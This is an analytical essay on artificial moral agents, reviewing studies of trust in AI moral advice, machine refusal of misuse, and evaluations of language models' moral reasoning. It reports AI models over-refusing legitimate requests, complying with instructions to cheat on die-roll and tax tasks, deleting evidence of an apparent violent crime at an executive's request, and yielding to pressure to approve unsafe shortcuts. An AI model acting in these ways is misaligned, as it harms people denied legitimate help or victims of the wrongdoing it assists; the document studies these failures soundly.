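
*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference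 in nuance. Another study, reported in Scientific American, found no significant difference between AI advice and Appiah's.

These ratings show how trustworthy the advice seemed to people who read it but did not have to follow it or live with the results.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, tested whether people's trust in moral advice depends on who they think is giving it. They ran four studies in the United Kingdom with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. They then saw the same advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI. Participants trusted the AI less (a standardised coefficient of 0.12), were less willing to trust it on other issues (0.25), and would blame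 someone more for following its advice (0.22). In the second study, with 1,030 people, the gap in trust was 0.29. Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human adviser.

### Whether people distrust a utilitarian machine

Myers and Everett also varied the advice. Some advisers were utilitarian, recommending whatever would do the most good overall, even if that meant killing someone. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, when the death was the means of saving the others, as with the baby. They trusted utilitarian advisers more when the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas away from a group and towards one person. But most participants agreed with the utilitarian advice in the side-effect cases. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants trusted utilitarians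 less in both kinds of dilemma.

The second study, which also controlled for agreement, found that participants penalized human advisers more than AI for recommending that someone kill. Participants were less surprised by utilitarian advice from an AI, which may explain the difference. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on an AI's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with its kind of moral reasoning.

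The last study is the most relevant to AMAs because it tested whether people trust an adviser that responds to morally relevant changes. In the study, 377 participants read about James, whose office will blow up unless he kills a randomly chosen colleague to save five others. In one variant, a woman called Julie had to decide instead, which should make no moral difference. In another, the killing would save about 1,000 people. Four advisers said whether to kill the colleague.

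| Adviser | James, saving 5 | Julie, saving 5 | James, saving about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never utilitarian | No | No | No |
| Sensitive to the number saved | No | No | Yes |
| Sensitive to who decides | No | Yes | No |

The differences in trust were large (partial η² = 0.40). Participants had the most trust in the adviser that always refused and the least in the one that changed its mind for Julie. They agreed with the adviser that was sensitive to numbers about as much as with the one that always refused, but they trusted the number-sensitive adviser less.

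This result is awkward for the argument from trust, because machine ethicists generally want machines that respond to morally relevant facts. Myers and Everett interpret it as a preference for consistent advisers. But consistency cannot be the whole explanation. The adviser that always recommended killing was also consistent, and participants did not trust it significantly more than the one that was sensitive to numbers. They may have wanted an adviser that would never tell anyone to kill an innocent person. If so, designers could satisfy them with a fixed prohibition, which requires very little moral reasoning.

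The evidence about machines that act is more limited. Myers and Everett cite an experiment by Young and Monroe (2019) on a self-driving car in a dilemma where a death would be a side effect. People trusted human decision-makers more than AI ones, and utilitarian decision-makers more than non-utilitarian ones. Aharoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people generally approved of self-driving cars that would kill one person to save five, but did not want to ride in one. People can therefore approve of a machine's ethics without being willing to rely on it.

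Some of the distrust may fade with experience. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in two experiments using 20 questions from "The Ethicist", people's trust in AI's moral guidance grew as they saw more of it. But if familiarity is enough to produce trust, machines may gain it whether or not they reason about morality.

### Sounding moral and being reliable

Winfield wrote in the joint reply that only proper field trials would show whether moral competence makes people trust robots more. The experiments by Aharoni, Dillion and Myers do not answer this question, because they compare AI with humans, or one kind of moral advice with another. Answering it would require comparing trust in the same machine with and without moral reasoning.

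A good trial would also need a third version of the machine. Suppose researchers gave three groups of patients different care robots. The first robot reminds its patient twice about a missed pill and then calls a nurse. The second weighs the danger of missing the pill against the patient's wishes. The third follows the first robot's fixed rule but talks about respecting the patient's choices. If patients trusted the third robot as much as the second, the moral language was probably producing the trust. The researchers would also have to check whether patients trusted each robot more when it was right than when it was wrong.

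Some evidence suggests that people respond to the way a machine talks. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which participants generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when the stakes were low. They credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency when the stakes were high. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations depends partly on how intelligent the agent seems, and that its voice can affect this.

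Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this tendency to seeing faces in clouds. They call it "linguistic pareidolia", the impression of a human-like mind behind fluent text. People may still respond as if there were such a mind even when they know the text comes from a computer. The researchers also warn that better performance could strengthen the illusion.

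A machine's track record may only weakly correct these impressions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that people decide whether to defer to a language model one response at a time, rather than on the basis of its past performance or good reasons alone. Someone who judges each answer by how it sounds may not become more cautious after a bad one.

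Users also see too few answers to measure a model's reliability. If a model gives a user good advice on ten independent moral problems, she can be 95% confident only that it gives bad advice on similar problems less than about 26% of the time. Yet she may have formed a high opinion of it after reading one paragraph. Even a long run of good answers would not show that the model acts well. Claude Mythos 5 could usually recognise an attack as harmful when asked, but still carried it out.

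A certifier could run the thousands of trials that a user cannot. The public would then be trusting the certification process, which could be used to test any machine, whether or not it reasons about morality. But certifiers would need better tests for moral reasoning. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find that existing evaluations mostly check whether a model's answers match people's values, and rarely whether it can identify and correctly apply the relevant moral principles. A certificate based on such tests would mainly show that the machine gives answers people like.

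## Preventing misuse: machines that refuse immoral requests

According to the argument from misuse, a machine that can morally evaluate requests can refuse immoral ones. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins illustrate this with *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 film in which a retired cat burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. A robot with moral judgement would presumably have refused to help him.

In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Erica Neely calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for developing AMAs. She points out that anyone can drop a heavy object out of a window onto somebody's head, and nobody concludes that all objects should be light. But someone who drops a brick acts alone, while Frank's robot does the work of an accomplice, and a human accomplice might have refused. The misuse argument therefore deserves more attention for machines that carry out instructions, because they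 replace people who could have objected.

The argument still depends on the machine recognising wrongful requests and refusing them without also refusing too many innocent ones. The refusal also has to make a difference, which it won't if Frank can commit the burglary alone or borrow another robot that will help him.

### The breathalyser and the fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it is often unclear what counts as misuse, and that a machine that overrules its user restricts her autonomy. They imagine a couple drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties rather than results, would supposedly not let the car start because nobody should drive after drinking. A utilitarian might let her go to save her life, unless she would crash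 and kill two other people. This is unfair to deontologists, many of whom let one duty give way to another, but the example does show that it can be hard to tell what counts as misuse.

Formosa and Ryan reply that a car without moral judgement does no better, since it traps her without considering her situation. That is true, but a car with moral judgement would have only a breath sample and perhaps her word that she is in danger. A drunk driver who just wanted to get home could say the same. Unless the car can tell the two apart, it must either accept every such claim, which makes the lock useless, or reject them all, as an ordinary lock does.

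Adam Poulsen would never make a breathalyser an artificial moral agent, because its main purpose is safety and there might be situations where both starting the car and refusing to start it could cause harm. But an ordinary breathalyser lock is used in the same situations, and it always stops a drunk driver from starting the car. A designer could improve on it without any moral reasoning by adding an emergency button that starts the car, limits its speed and calls the police, which would deter most drunk drivers but not someone in a real emergency.

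In the critics' other case, an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Neely thinks whether the robot should bring it depends on what the robot is for. She follows Aristotle, who thought a thing was good if it performed its function well, so a knife that is good for buttering bread is bad for butchering a deer. If the robot merely extends its owner's reach, like a grabbing tool for high shelves, it should bring the wine. If its job is to look after the owner's health, it should probably refuse, because the owner consented in advance to some paternalism by accepting the robot.

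Prior consent justifies the robot's refusal less than it seems to. A woman who agreed to have a robot watch her health did not necessarily agree to let it overrule her months later when she asks for wine at dinner. If she is free to withdraw her consent, asking for the wine may be how she does it. Neely herself notes that patients may refuse treatment, and that in palliative care the wine might do more good than harm. She concludes that a care robot could well be better as an AMA, since it could consider these factors.

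Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson treat the patient's request for wine as a conflict between two duties that their kind of robot would weigh, respecting the patient's autonomy and preventing harm. They add that a doctor might have told the robot to contact her if the patient drank more than a certain amount, because heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or react dangerously with his medicines. The robot should then call her and not bring the wine. In this version, though, the doctor made the moral judgement, and the robot only applies a threshold, like the insulin machine that Cave and colleagues describe.

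Formosa and Ryan think a relative should usually fetch the drink, and that a robot guided by expert judgement would be at least as well placed to decide as many relatives. Poulsen would always put wellbeing ahead of pleasure, which suggests leaving the bottle in the kitchen. These advocates might therefore build robots that gave opposite answers, which supports the critics' complaint. The answer also matters more the less the patient can do for herself. A refusal is a nuisance if she can walk to the kitchen, but otherwise it lets the robot control what she drinks.

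The burglary is easier to judge than either of the other cases because Frank's autonomy doesn't entitle him to help with stealing. The argument from misuse is strongest when the user wants to harm somebody else.

### A fixed rule or a moral judgement

Many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes. They detect features of the printed design and stop, without representing forgery or why it is wrong. A fixed refusal rule like this blocks whatever fits a description. A machine that makes a moral judgement considers why a request might be wrong, so it can make exceptions when the usual reason does not apply.

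The argument from misuse requires only that machines refuse immoral requests, and a fixed rule can make them do that. A rule is enough when hardly anyone has a good reason to make the requests it covers. Moral judgement has an advantage when the same request may be right from one person and wrong from another. Advocates of building artificial moral agents therefore have to show that such cases are common and that the machine's judgement would determine what it refused.

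Evidence from language models is not encouraging on the last point. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a model to generate 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In most of them, the rule was plainly unjust or absurd, the authority had no right to impose it, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. In the control cases, the rule deserved obedience.

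The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The models were somewhat sensitive to the difference between requests to evade a bad rule and the controls, giving usable help with 24.6% of the former and 4.2% of the latter. Otherwise they refused, or offered sympathy and general information that did not let the user do what they had asked. Even when requests did not call for dangerous knowledge, the models declined 59.6% of them.

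In 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. This figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the automated judge overcounted such discussion. Even so, models often raised reasons against a rule but still declined to help. Grok 4 helped more often, with 58% of the requests to evade bad rules, but it also helped with a third of the controls.

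Pattison and colleagues call this a failure of moral reasoning. That may be a little harsh, because a model has only the user's word that a landlord's rule is discriminatory, and a tenant with a bad case might make the same claim. But if the models were judging the requests, their judgements made little difference to their answers.

In *TenetBench* (2026), a test built mainly on Russian professional codes of ethics, eleven of the models made the opposite mistake. When asked for content that conflicted with the relevant code, they usually produced it, mostly without comment. The models largely identified the same requests as improper but differed in how many of those they declined. The stricter models still helped with a similar but legitimate request for each one they declined, so a model can be strict without refusing everything that looks improper.

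### Asking a machine to cheat

The best evidence that machines remove a human check on wrongdoing comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments and was published in *Nature*. Participants saw a die roll on a screen and reported the result, earning one cent for each point they reported. Over ten rolls, anyone willing to lie could earn 60 cents by reporting a six every time.

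In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the program. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a two, report a six". Some chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program on: honest, somewhat dishonest, or always six. Others set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

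| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through a program, by writing rules | About 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing training data | About 50% |
| Through a program, by setting the dial | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 participants, had very similar results when those offered a program could choose whether to use it. The researchers' explanation is that people avoid dishonesty partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and it is easier not to see themselves that way if they never have to spell out the lie.

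This is a problem for the argument from misuse, because the people who used the dial never made an immoral request, since plenty of honest businesses want to maximise profit. A machine that only screened its instructions would have found nothing to refuse, so the machine would also have to judge how it pursues the goal.

In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. When the instructions asked for maximum cheating, 42% of the human agents complied fully, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the results, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. With no added safeguards, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3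 79%.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, 26% of human agents complied, as did 61% of GPT-4's responses. People and GPT-4 were equally likely to refuse outright and declare everything, at 35% each. The other 39% of people declared part of the income, cheating by less than they were asked to. GPT-4 did this only 4% of the time.

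The researchers then added three kinds of message to the die-roll task. One reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. Another reminded it that reporting the die roll inaccurately is dishonest. The third said that the model was not permitted to misreport a roll under any circumstances. Each message appeared either in the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's request.

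Every combination of message and position made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's request. This combination also worked best in the tax task, although other messages at the end of the request also worked well in that task for every model except Llama.

A specific prohibition therefore worked better than an appeal to moral values. This result favours fixed rules over moral judgement, at least in a narrow task. But someone has to foresee the task and write the prohibition. A user who wants to cheat won't add it, so the company offering the service would have to attach it automatically. That is easy for die rolls but much harder for an assistant that handles any kind of office work.

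### Whether newer models refuse

The developers had released all four of those models by the end of 2024. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models in January 2026 on a much more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the executive in the basement, then wrote to a colleague that he was stuck there and bleeding. The executive told the model he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the man's messages.

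Twelve of the models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs, often after reasoning explicitly about the crime. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never obeyed, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. This is only one scenario, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with almost every request to cheat at dice. Its willingness to refuse one kind of wrong did not reliably predict its willingness to refuse another, perhaps because its training covered violent crime better than petty dishonesty.

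The leading models have since become much harder to pressure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) placed 19 models in small teams where a teammate pushed them to take an unsafe shortcut or to go along with a false or hidden result. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed at least 93% of these tests. In larger teams, collective pressure led to more unsafe approvals. Because the pressure came from a teammate rather than from the person giving the orders, the results are weaker evidence of whether a model would refuse its user.

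Some models that anyone can download did far worse. Nemotron 3 Ultra passed 56% of the tests of each kind, and gpt-oss-120b passed 59% of the tests on unsafe shortcuts and 38% of those on reporting misconduct. The gap limits what refusal can achieve, because someone who wants help with fraud can look for a model that provides it. An executive like Rivasseau's would probably also choose the company's software. Refusal protects better against people who cannot choose the machine, such as an employee using the firm's payment system or a visitor giving orders to a hospital robot.

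### How many refusals would be mistakes

Suppose a machine receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. It then refuses 95 harmful requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes, even though it handles about 99% of all requests correctly.

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests the machine stops, and *f* the share of legitimate requests it refuses, the proportion of refusals that are mistakes is

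$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+db}$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| The machine stops every harmful request | 100 | 999 | 91% |
| It wrongly refuses 0.1% of the rest, not 1% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 10 requests are harmful, not 100 | About 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
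| 1,000 requests are harmful | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 10,000 requests are harmful | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |

Catching more of the harmful requests barely changes the result. The result improves a great deal if the machine refuses fewer harmless requests, or if it works somewhere that harmful requests are common. But models that catch more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Pattison and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models by Justin Cui and others, which found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless requests. Harmless requests can closely resemble harmful ones, as when a shopkeeper asks how shoplifters operate in order to catch them.

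Whether the machine should refuse depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the share of refusals that are mistaken. With the original figures, the machine mistakenly refuses about ten and a half legitimate requests for every harmful one it blocks. That would be acceptable if the harmful requests were for help with a nerve agent and the legitimate users merely had to consult a textbook, but not if the machine was stopping petty fraud and some of the people it turned away were trying to escape a violent partner. Anthropic's constitution recommends this kind of reasoning. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, and to refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to cause harm.

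Moral judgement could reduce the mistakes, but only if the machine can learn something that distinguishes the shopkeeper from the thief. It might ask a question, although a thief can lie. The machine could instead flag suspicious requests for a person to check. In the example, that person would look at 1,094 requests instead of 100,000, and could approve most of the 999 legitimate ones. Users would lose time and some privacy, and the machine would be an adviser rather than an AMA.

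### When someone corrupts the machine

Alan Winfield thinks people could misuse AMAs themselves by tricking them into misbehaving or hacking them. Dieter Vanderelst could easily turn a helpful robot aggressive because its ethical rules took up only a few lines of code, and he had to change less than one. Winfield concedes that hackers can attack any robot, but thinks ethical ones are unusually vulnerable because corrupting their rules is so dangerous.

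Corrupting a robot like Vanderelst's is more dangerous than disabling a photocopier's banknote check, because the corrupted robot may set out to do harm, while the photocopier just becomes an ordinary photocopier. This is a good reason to keep the part of a machine that refuses requests separate from the part that chooses its goals, and to limit who can change either.

No single line of code contains a language model's ethics, but people can mislead the model without touching its code. If its refusal depends on the circumstances, a user can lie about them. A fixed rule is harder to get around this way because it ignores the user's account, but for the same reason it would trap the woman in the car.

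### Who decides what counts as misuse

Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that somebody has to choose a machine's ethical settings, and mention users, manufacturers and regulators as candidates. They regard the choice as a complication rather than a reason not to build AMAs. It is a more serious problem for the argument from misuse, because a machine's refusal prevents misuse only if the person trying to misuse it cannot switch the refusal off. Frank's robot, for example, will help with the burglary if Frank controls its settings.

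Manufacturers currently make most of these decisions for language models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution also gives the company more weight than businesses and users, but does not ask for blind obedience. For example, it says that Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. But it also says that Claude may object to being corrected or shut down but should not try to resist.

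This is an unusual thing for a company to publish, and it at least gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. It offers limited protection against Anthropic itself, which also trains the model and can rewrite the document. A manufacturer that wanted to misuse its own machine could first remove the refusal.

Regulators could set the standard instead. Cave and colleagues point out that societies often settle moral disagreements well enough to act together, through courts, votes and public consultations that people accept as legitimate. This approach would suit a breathalyser lock, since a legislature can debate the emergency button before anyone needs it. It is more troubling for a general assistant, because a government could define misuse to include evading censorship, and the assistant would then refuse to help the journalist.

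Professional codes are another possible source of standards, and *TenetBench* shows that developers can test models against them clause by clause. A nurse's robot could follow the code that already binds the nurse. But most people who use a chatbot at home are not acting in a profession, and no professional code covers requests such as asking for a fourth glass of wine.

The standard has to protect people who give the machine no instructions, whoever sets it. In Rivasseau's scenario, the executive had authority over the model and the bleeding employee had none, so ranking instructions by authority alone would have favoured the executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both add absolute prohibitions that no business or user can lift, and these leave less to the machine's judgment than any other part of the system.

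## The claim that machines would reason about morality better than people

Absolute prohibitions make sense if designers trust their own judgement more than the machine's. Some advocates of AMAs expect the machine's judgement to become better than the designers', because a machine could be impartial, would never get tired, and would have no emotions to mislead it.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite James Gips's suggestion that a robot could live as a moral saint. He imagined a government or a rich philanthropist building thousands of such robots and sending them out to help people. Gips was describing better conduct more than better reasoning. Most people know they ought to visit a lonely relative but stay at home because they are tired, whereas a robot with no wants of its own would go.

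In 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich went much further, arguing that evolution has hardwired people to be immoral and that humanity should "exit the stage" and leave the planet to machines that would be a vast improvement. Formosa and Ryan take his point to be that robots would lack our worst evolved traits, such as racism and sexism. But evolution also gave people compassion and a sense of fairness, and a machine that learns from human writing also learns from what racists have written. Even if the machines did turn out better, Dietrich's conclusion would not follow, because much of the point of being moral is to treat people well, and his plan would leave no people to treat well.

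The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the most modest and most detailed claim. He requires only that his robots break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do.

All three arguments have the same structure:

1. There is a standard by which moral decisions are better or worse.
2. Machines would meet that standard better than people.
3. Whoever meets it better should make the decisions.

"Better" can mean better at applying norms that people already agree on, at reasoning about a hard case, or at finding moral truths that nobody has recognised yet. Arkin needs only the claim that machines would be better at applying agreed norms. Surprisingly, Dietrich also needs only this claim, because he condemns humanity for things that most humans already condemn.

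### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Arkin's evidence about soldiers came mainly from a 2006 survey in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General. About 10% of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilans, for example by kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. More than a third thought torture acceptable if it would save a comrade's life. Troops who reported a lot of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those who reported little. Arkin concluded that a robot could do better, since it would not get angry or want revenge, and could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot.

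These figures show that the human record is poor, but they give little evidence about how well people reason about morality. A soldier who kicks a prisoner usually knows the rule against it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins report the further argument that military robots would not rape or pillage. That is true, but it is also true of tanks, which do not reason at all, so it does not show that robots would reason about morality better than soldiers.

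The software Arkin designed to keep a robot within the law is the Ethical Governor. He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast, and it sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the weapons. It works in four steps:

1. The robot's control system proposes to fire at a target.
2. The governor gathers evidence from the sensors and the mission data about what the target is, how certain the identification is, and what is nearby.
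3. It checks the proposal against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules for that mission. One violation is enough to block the shot. There must also be an obligation that calls for it, such as an order to attack targets of that kind.
4. It compares the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions, and looks for the combination that would do the job with the least harm to civilians. If even the best combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot holds its fire.

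Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. One scenario recreated an incident in Afghanistan in which an American drone found a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The governor blocked the strike because the fighters were in a cemetery, which the rules protected.

People did most of the moral thinking in this system beforehand. Diplomats negotiated the laws, officers wrote the mission's rules, and somebody told the robot how important the target was. The governor only ensures that the check is never skipped. That could be very valuable, but it hardly amounts to reasoning about morality better than people do.

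### Telling who is a civilian

Noel Sharkey objects mainly to the second step, because the governor's decisions can only be as good as its evidence. A camera can pick out a person holding something long and thin, but no sensor detects whether he is a civilian. The law is little help to a programmer, since it defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. Sharkey also points out that people have not agreed on a unit for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, so the fourth step relies on a number somebody has to make up.

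Image recognition has improved much since Sharkey wrote this in 2012, but that solves only part of the problem. A man with a rifle may be guarding his goats or a bomb factory, and telling which requires judging his intentions. Soldiers get this wrong too. A fair test would compare their mistakes with a robot's in the same situations, but Arkin's survey covers only soldiers.

A robot that never gets angry could still wrongly shoot more people than soldiers do if it makes more mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with civilians, soldiers wrongly shoot four people, one in anger and three because they mistake them for fighters. A robot that makes twice as many of these mistakes would wrongly shoot six.

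The philosopher Robert Sparrow shares the worry about evidence, but he also has an objection that would apply even if robots had perfect sensors. As Formosa and Ryan summarise it, using robots to kill people expresses disrespect for the humanity of our enemies. Sparrow thinks that even soldiers trying to kill each other have a relationship in which each can recognise the other as a person. George Orwell described such a moment from the Spanish Civil War, when he could not bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran. Arkin's governor would not have prohibited the shot, because the soldier was a lawful target.

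Sparrow's objection may also condemn much of modern warfare, because a gunner who fires a shell at a map reference does not recognise anyone's humanity either. He could answer that a person at least decided to fire the shell. He is disputing the third step of the argument. If he is right, even a robot that obeyed the laws of war better than any soldier should not decide whom to kill.

Sharkey's remaining objection is about accountability. Formosa and Ryan quote his view that it is "not a moral option" to use a weapon when it is unclear who is responsible for what it does. They reply that regulators can assign responsibility for a machine's actions, as the law already makes owners responsible for what their dogs do. But they accept that the concerns about military robots might justify an outright ban.

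### Whether "better" requires moral truth

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machines could be better at morality only if there were a standard of moral truth to judge them by. They think this assumes moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. It would also require that people can know those truths. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Error theorists hold that there are no moral truths, and moral sceptics hold that nobody can know them even if they exist.

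The objection does not defeat the claim that machines would apply agreed norms better than people. One football referee can apply the offside rule better than another, even though the rule is a human invention. Similarly, a robot that never fired on a hospital would follow the laws of war better than a soldier who did. An error theorist could accept this without believing in moral truth.

Formosa and Ryan answer the objection with an example. A car suddenly has to either swerve into a tree, killing its passenger, or carry on and kill a child. A human driver has no time to think and acts on instinct, but the car might have time to weigh the moral considerations. Formosa and Ryan say it is morally better to weigh them before a life-and-death decision, so the machine could act better than the human. This claim does not require moral realism.

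This example does rely on the standard that considered decisions are better than instinctive ones. But people on either side of the debate over moral realism could accept that standard, because it concerns how to reason well about a case. The example's main weakness is that it shows only that the car would reason *more* than the driver. If the car weighed the considerations badly, it might do worse. The driver is also too easy a comparison, and the car's reasoning should have to produce better decisions than a rule that its designers wrote in advance.

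The philosopher Seth Lazar offers another standard that does not depend on realism. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* follows John Rawls in assuming that a free society will contain deep moral disagreement. Lazar judges a model's answer by whether it is reasonable, meaning that it falls within a socially acceptable range and the model has argued for it well, rather than by whether it matches the objectively right one. This makes "better" easier to test but limits what it can mean. A machine could be better than people at staying within the range, or at arguing for its answers, but the standard will not always determine which of two reasonable answers is right.

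The critics' objection is much stronger against the idea that machines would discover new moral truths. They say people would have to accept such a discovery on faith. This is slightly overstated, because the machine could give reasons. When Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that the suffering of animals matters, readers who had never thought about it could follow him because they already believed that suffering was bad. But the further a discovery departed from what people already believe, the fewer shared premises the machine could argue from.

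It is also unclear how anyone would train such a machine. Formosa and Ryan point out that programs became expert at Go although nobody could write down what that expertise consists of, and they suggest that morality may be similar. But a Go program can play millions of games and count its wins, and morality has no equivalent of a win. A machine trained on people's approval would learn what people approve of, which may not be what is right. The claims Gips and Dietrich make do not depend on moral discoveries, at least in the passages the critics quote, so the realism objection does not apply to them.

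### How well language models analyse a dilemma

Researchers have tested the claim about reasoning through a hard case more than the others. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, almost two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write marking schemes for 1,000 dilemmas. The model advises a person in 59% of the dilemmas and has to decide for itself in the rest, such as one in which a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

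A marking scheme of this kind, called a rubric, lists things that a good answer should include or avoid, each with a weight from −3 to +3. Suppose the dilemma is about a patient who refuses her medicine. A short rubric might give 3 points for recognising her right to refuse, 2 for asking whether she understands the risk, and −3 for recommending that someone hide the pill in her food. An answer that defends her right, doesn't mention her understanding and doesn't recommend hiding the pill has met criteria worth 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. The real rubrics contain 23 criteria on average. A second expert reviews each rubric before another language model uses it to mark the answers.

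This method has the advantage of not requiring one correct verdict. Two answers can reach opposite conclusions and both score well if they take the right things into account.

The models did well at avoiding harmful recommendations, with their written reasoning meeting about 80% of the criteria. They did worst at explaining how competing considerations bear on one another, meeting 42% or 48% of the criteria, depending on which of two averages in the paper one uses. Skill at mathematics or coding did not predict a model's score, and within several families of models the smallest scored highest.

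These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. Chiu and colleagues offer a partial comparison, having asked some of their experts to write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. The best answers averaged 0.53, and high-quality answers defending the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. If scores run from 0 for the worst possible answer to 1 for a perfect one, as the description of the scoring suggests, the experts did worse than many models. But the printed formula runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 means they met about 77% of the weighted criteria. The experts also had little room to address 23 criteria in about 500 words.

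### The reanalysis

Zhu and Lazar argued in June 2026 that the original comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written rubrics while the models had written essays. They had each model write its own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, then used the same automated marker to check how much of the philosophers' content those rubrics contained.

| Model | Share of the philosophers' rubric that its own rubric captured | Score for its open-ended answer |
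|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Four small models | 81.2% to 86.2% | 53.5% to 58.4% |

So the models could identify far more of the relevant considerations than their essays included. This is strong evidence that they can pick out what matters in a written dilemma. It isn't evidence that they do so better than philosophers, because the score measures overlap with what a philosopher wrote, and even a score of 100% would only match that philosopher. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher would cover.

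The small models' results also suggest caution. They captured nearly as much as the large ones, but their essays were much worse. Listing considerations is evidently the easy part, and a model can do it without deciding which consideration should outweigh the others.

Zhu and Lazar's evidence that the models sometimes did better comes from what each side left out. In 100 cases, chosen to favour the humans, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Much of the difference concerns how to present an answer, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On points about consequences, duties or rights, and the obligations of a role, the models led by only 1,448 to 1,330. The philosophers more often noticed specific consequences, such as the effect on somebody's career, while the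 models more often noticed deception and humiliation.

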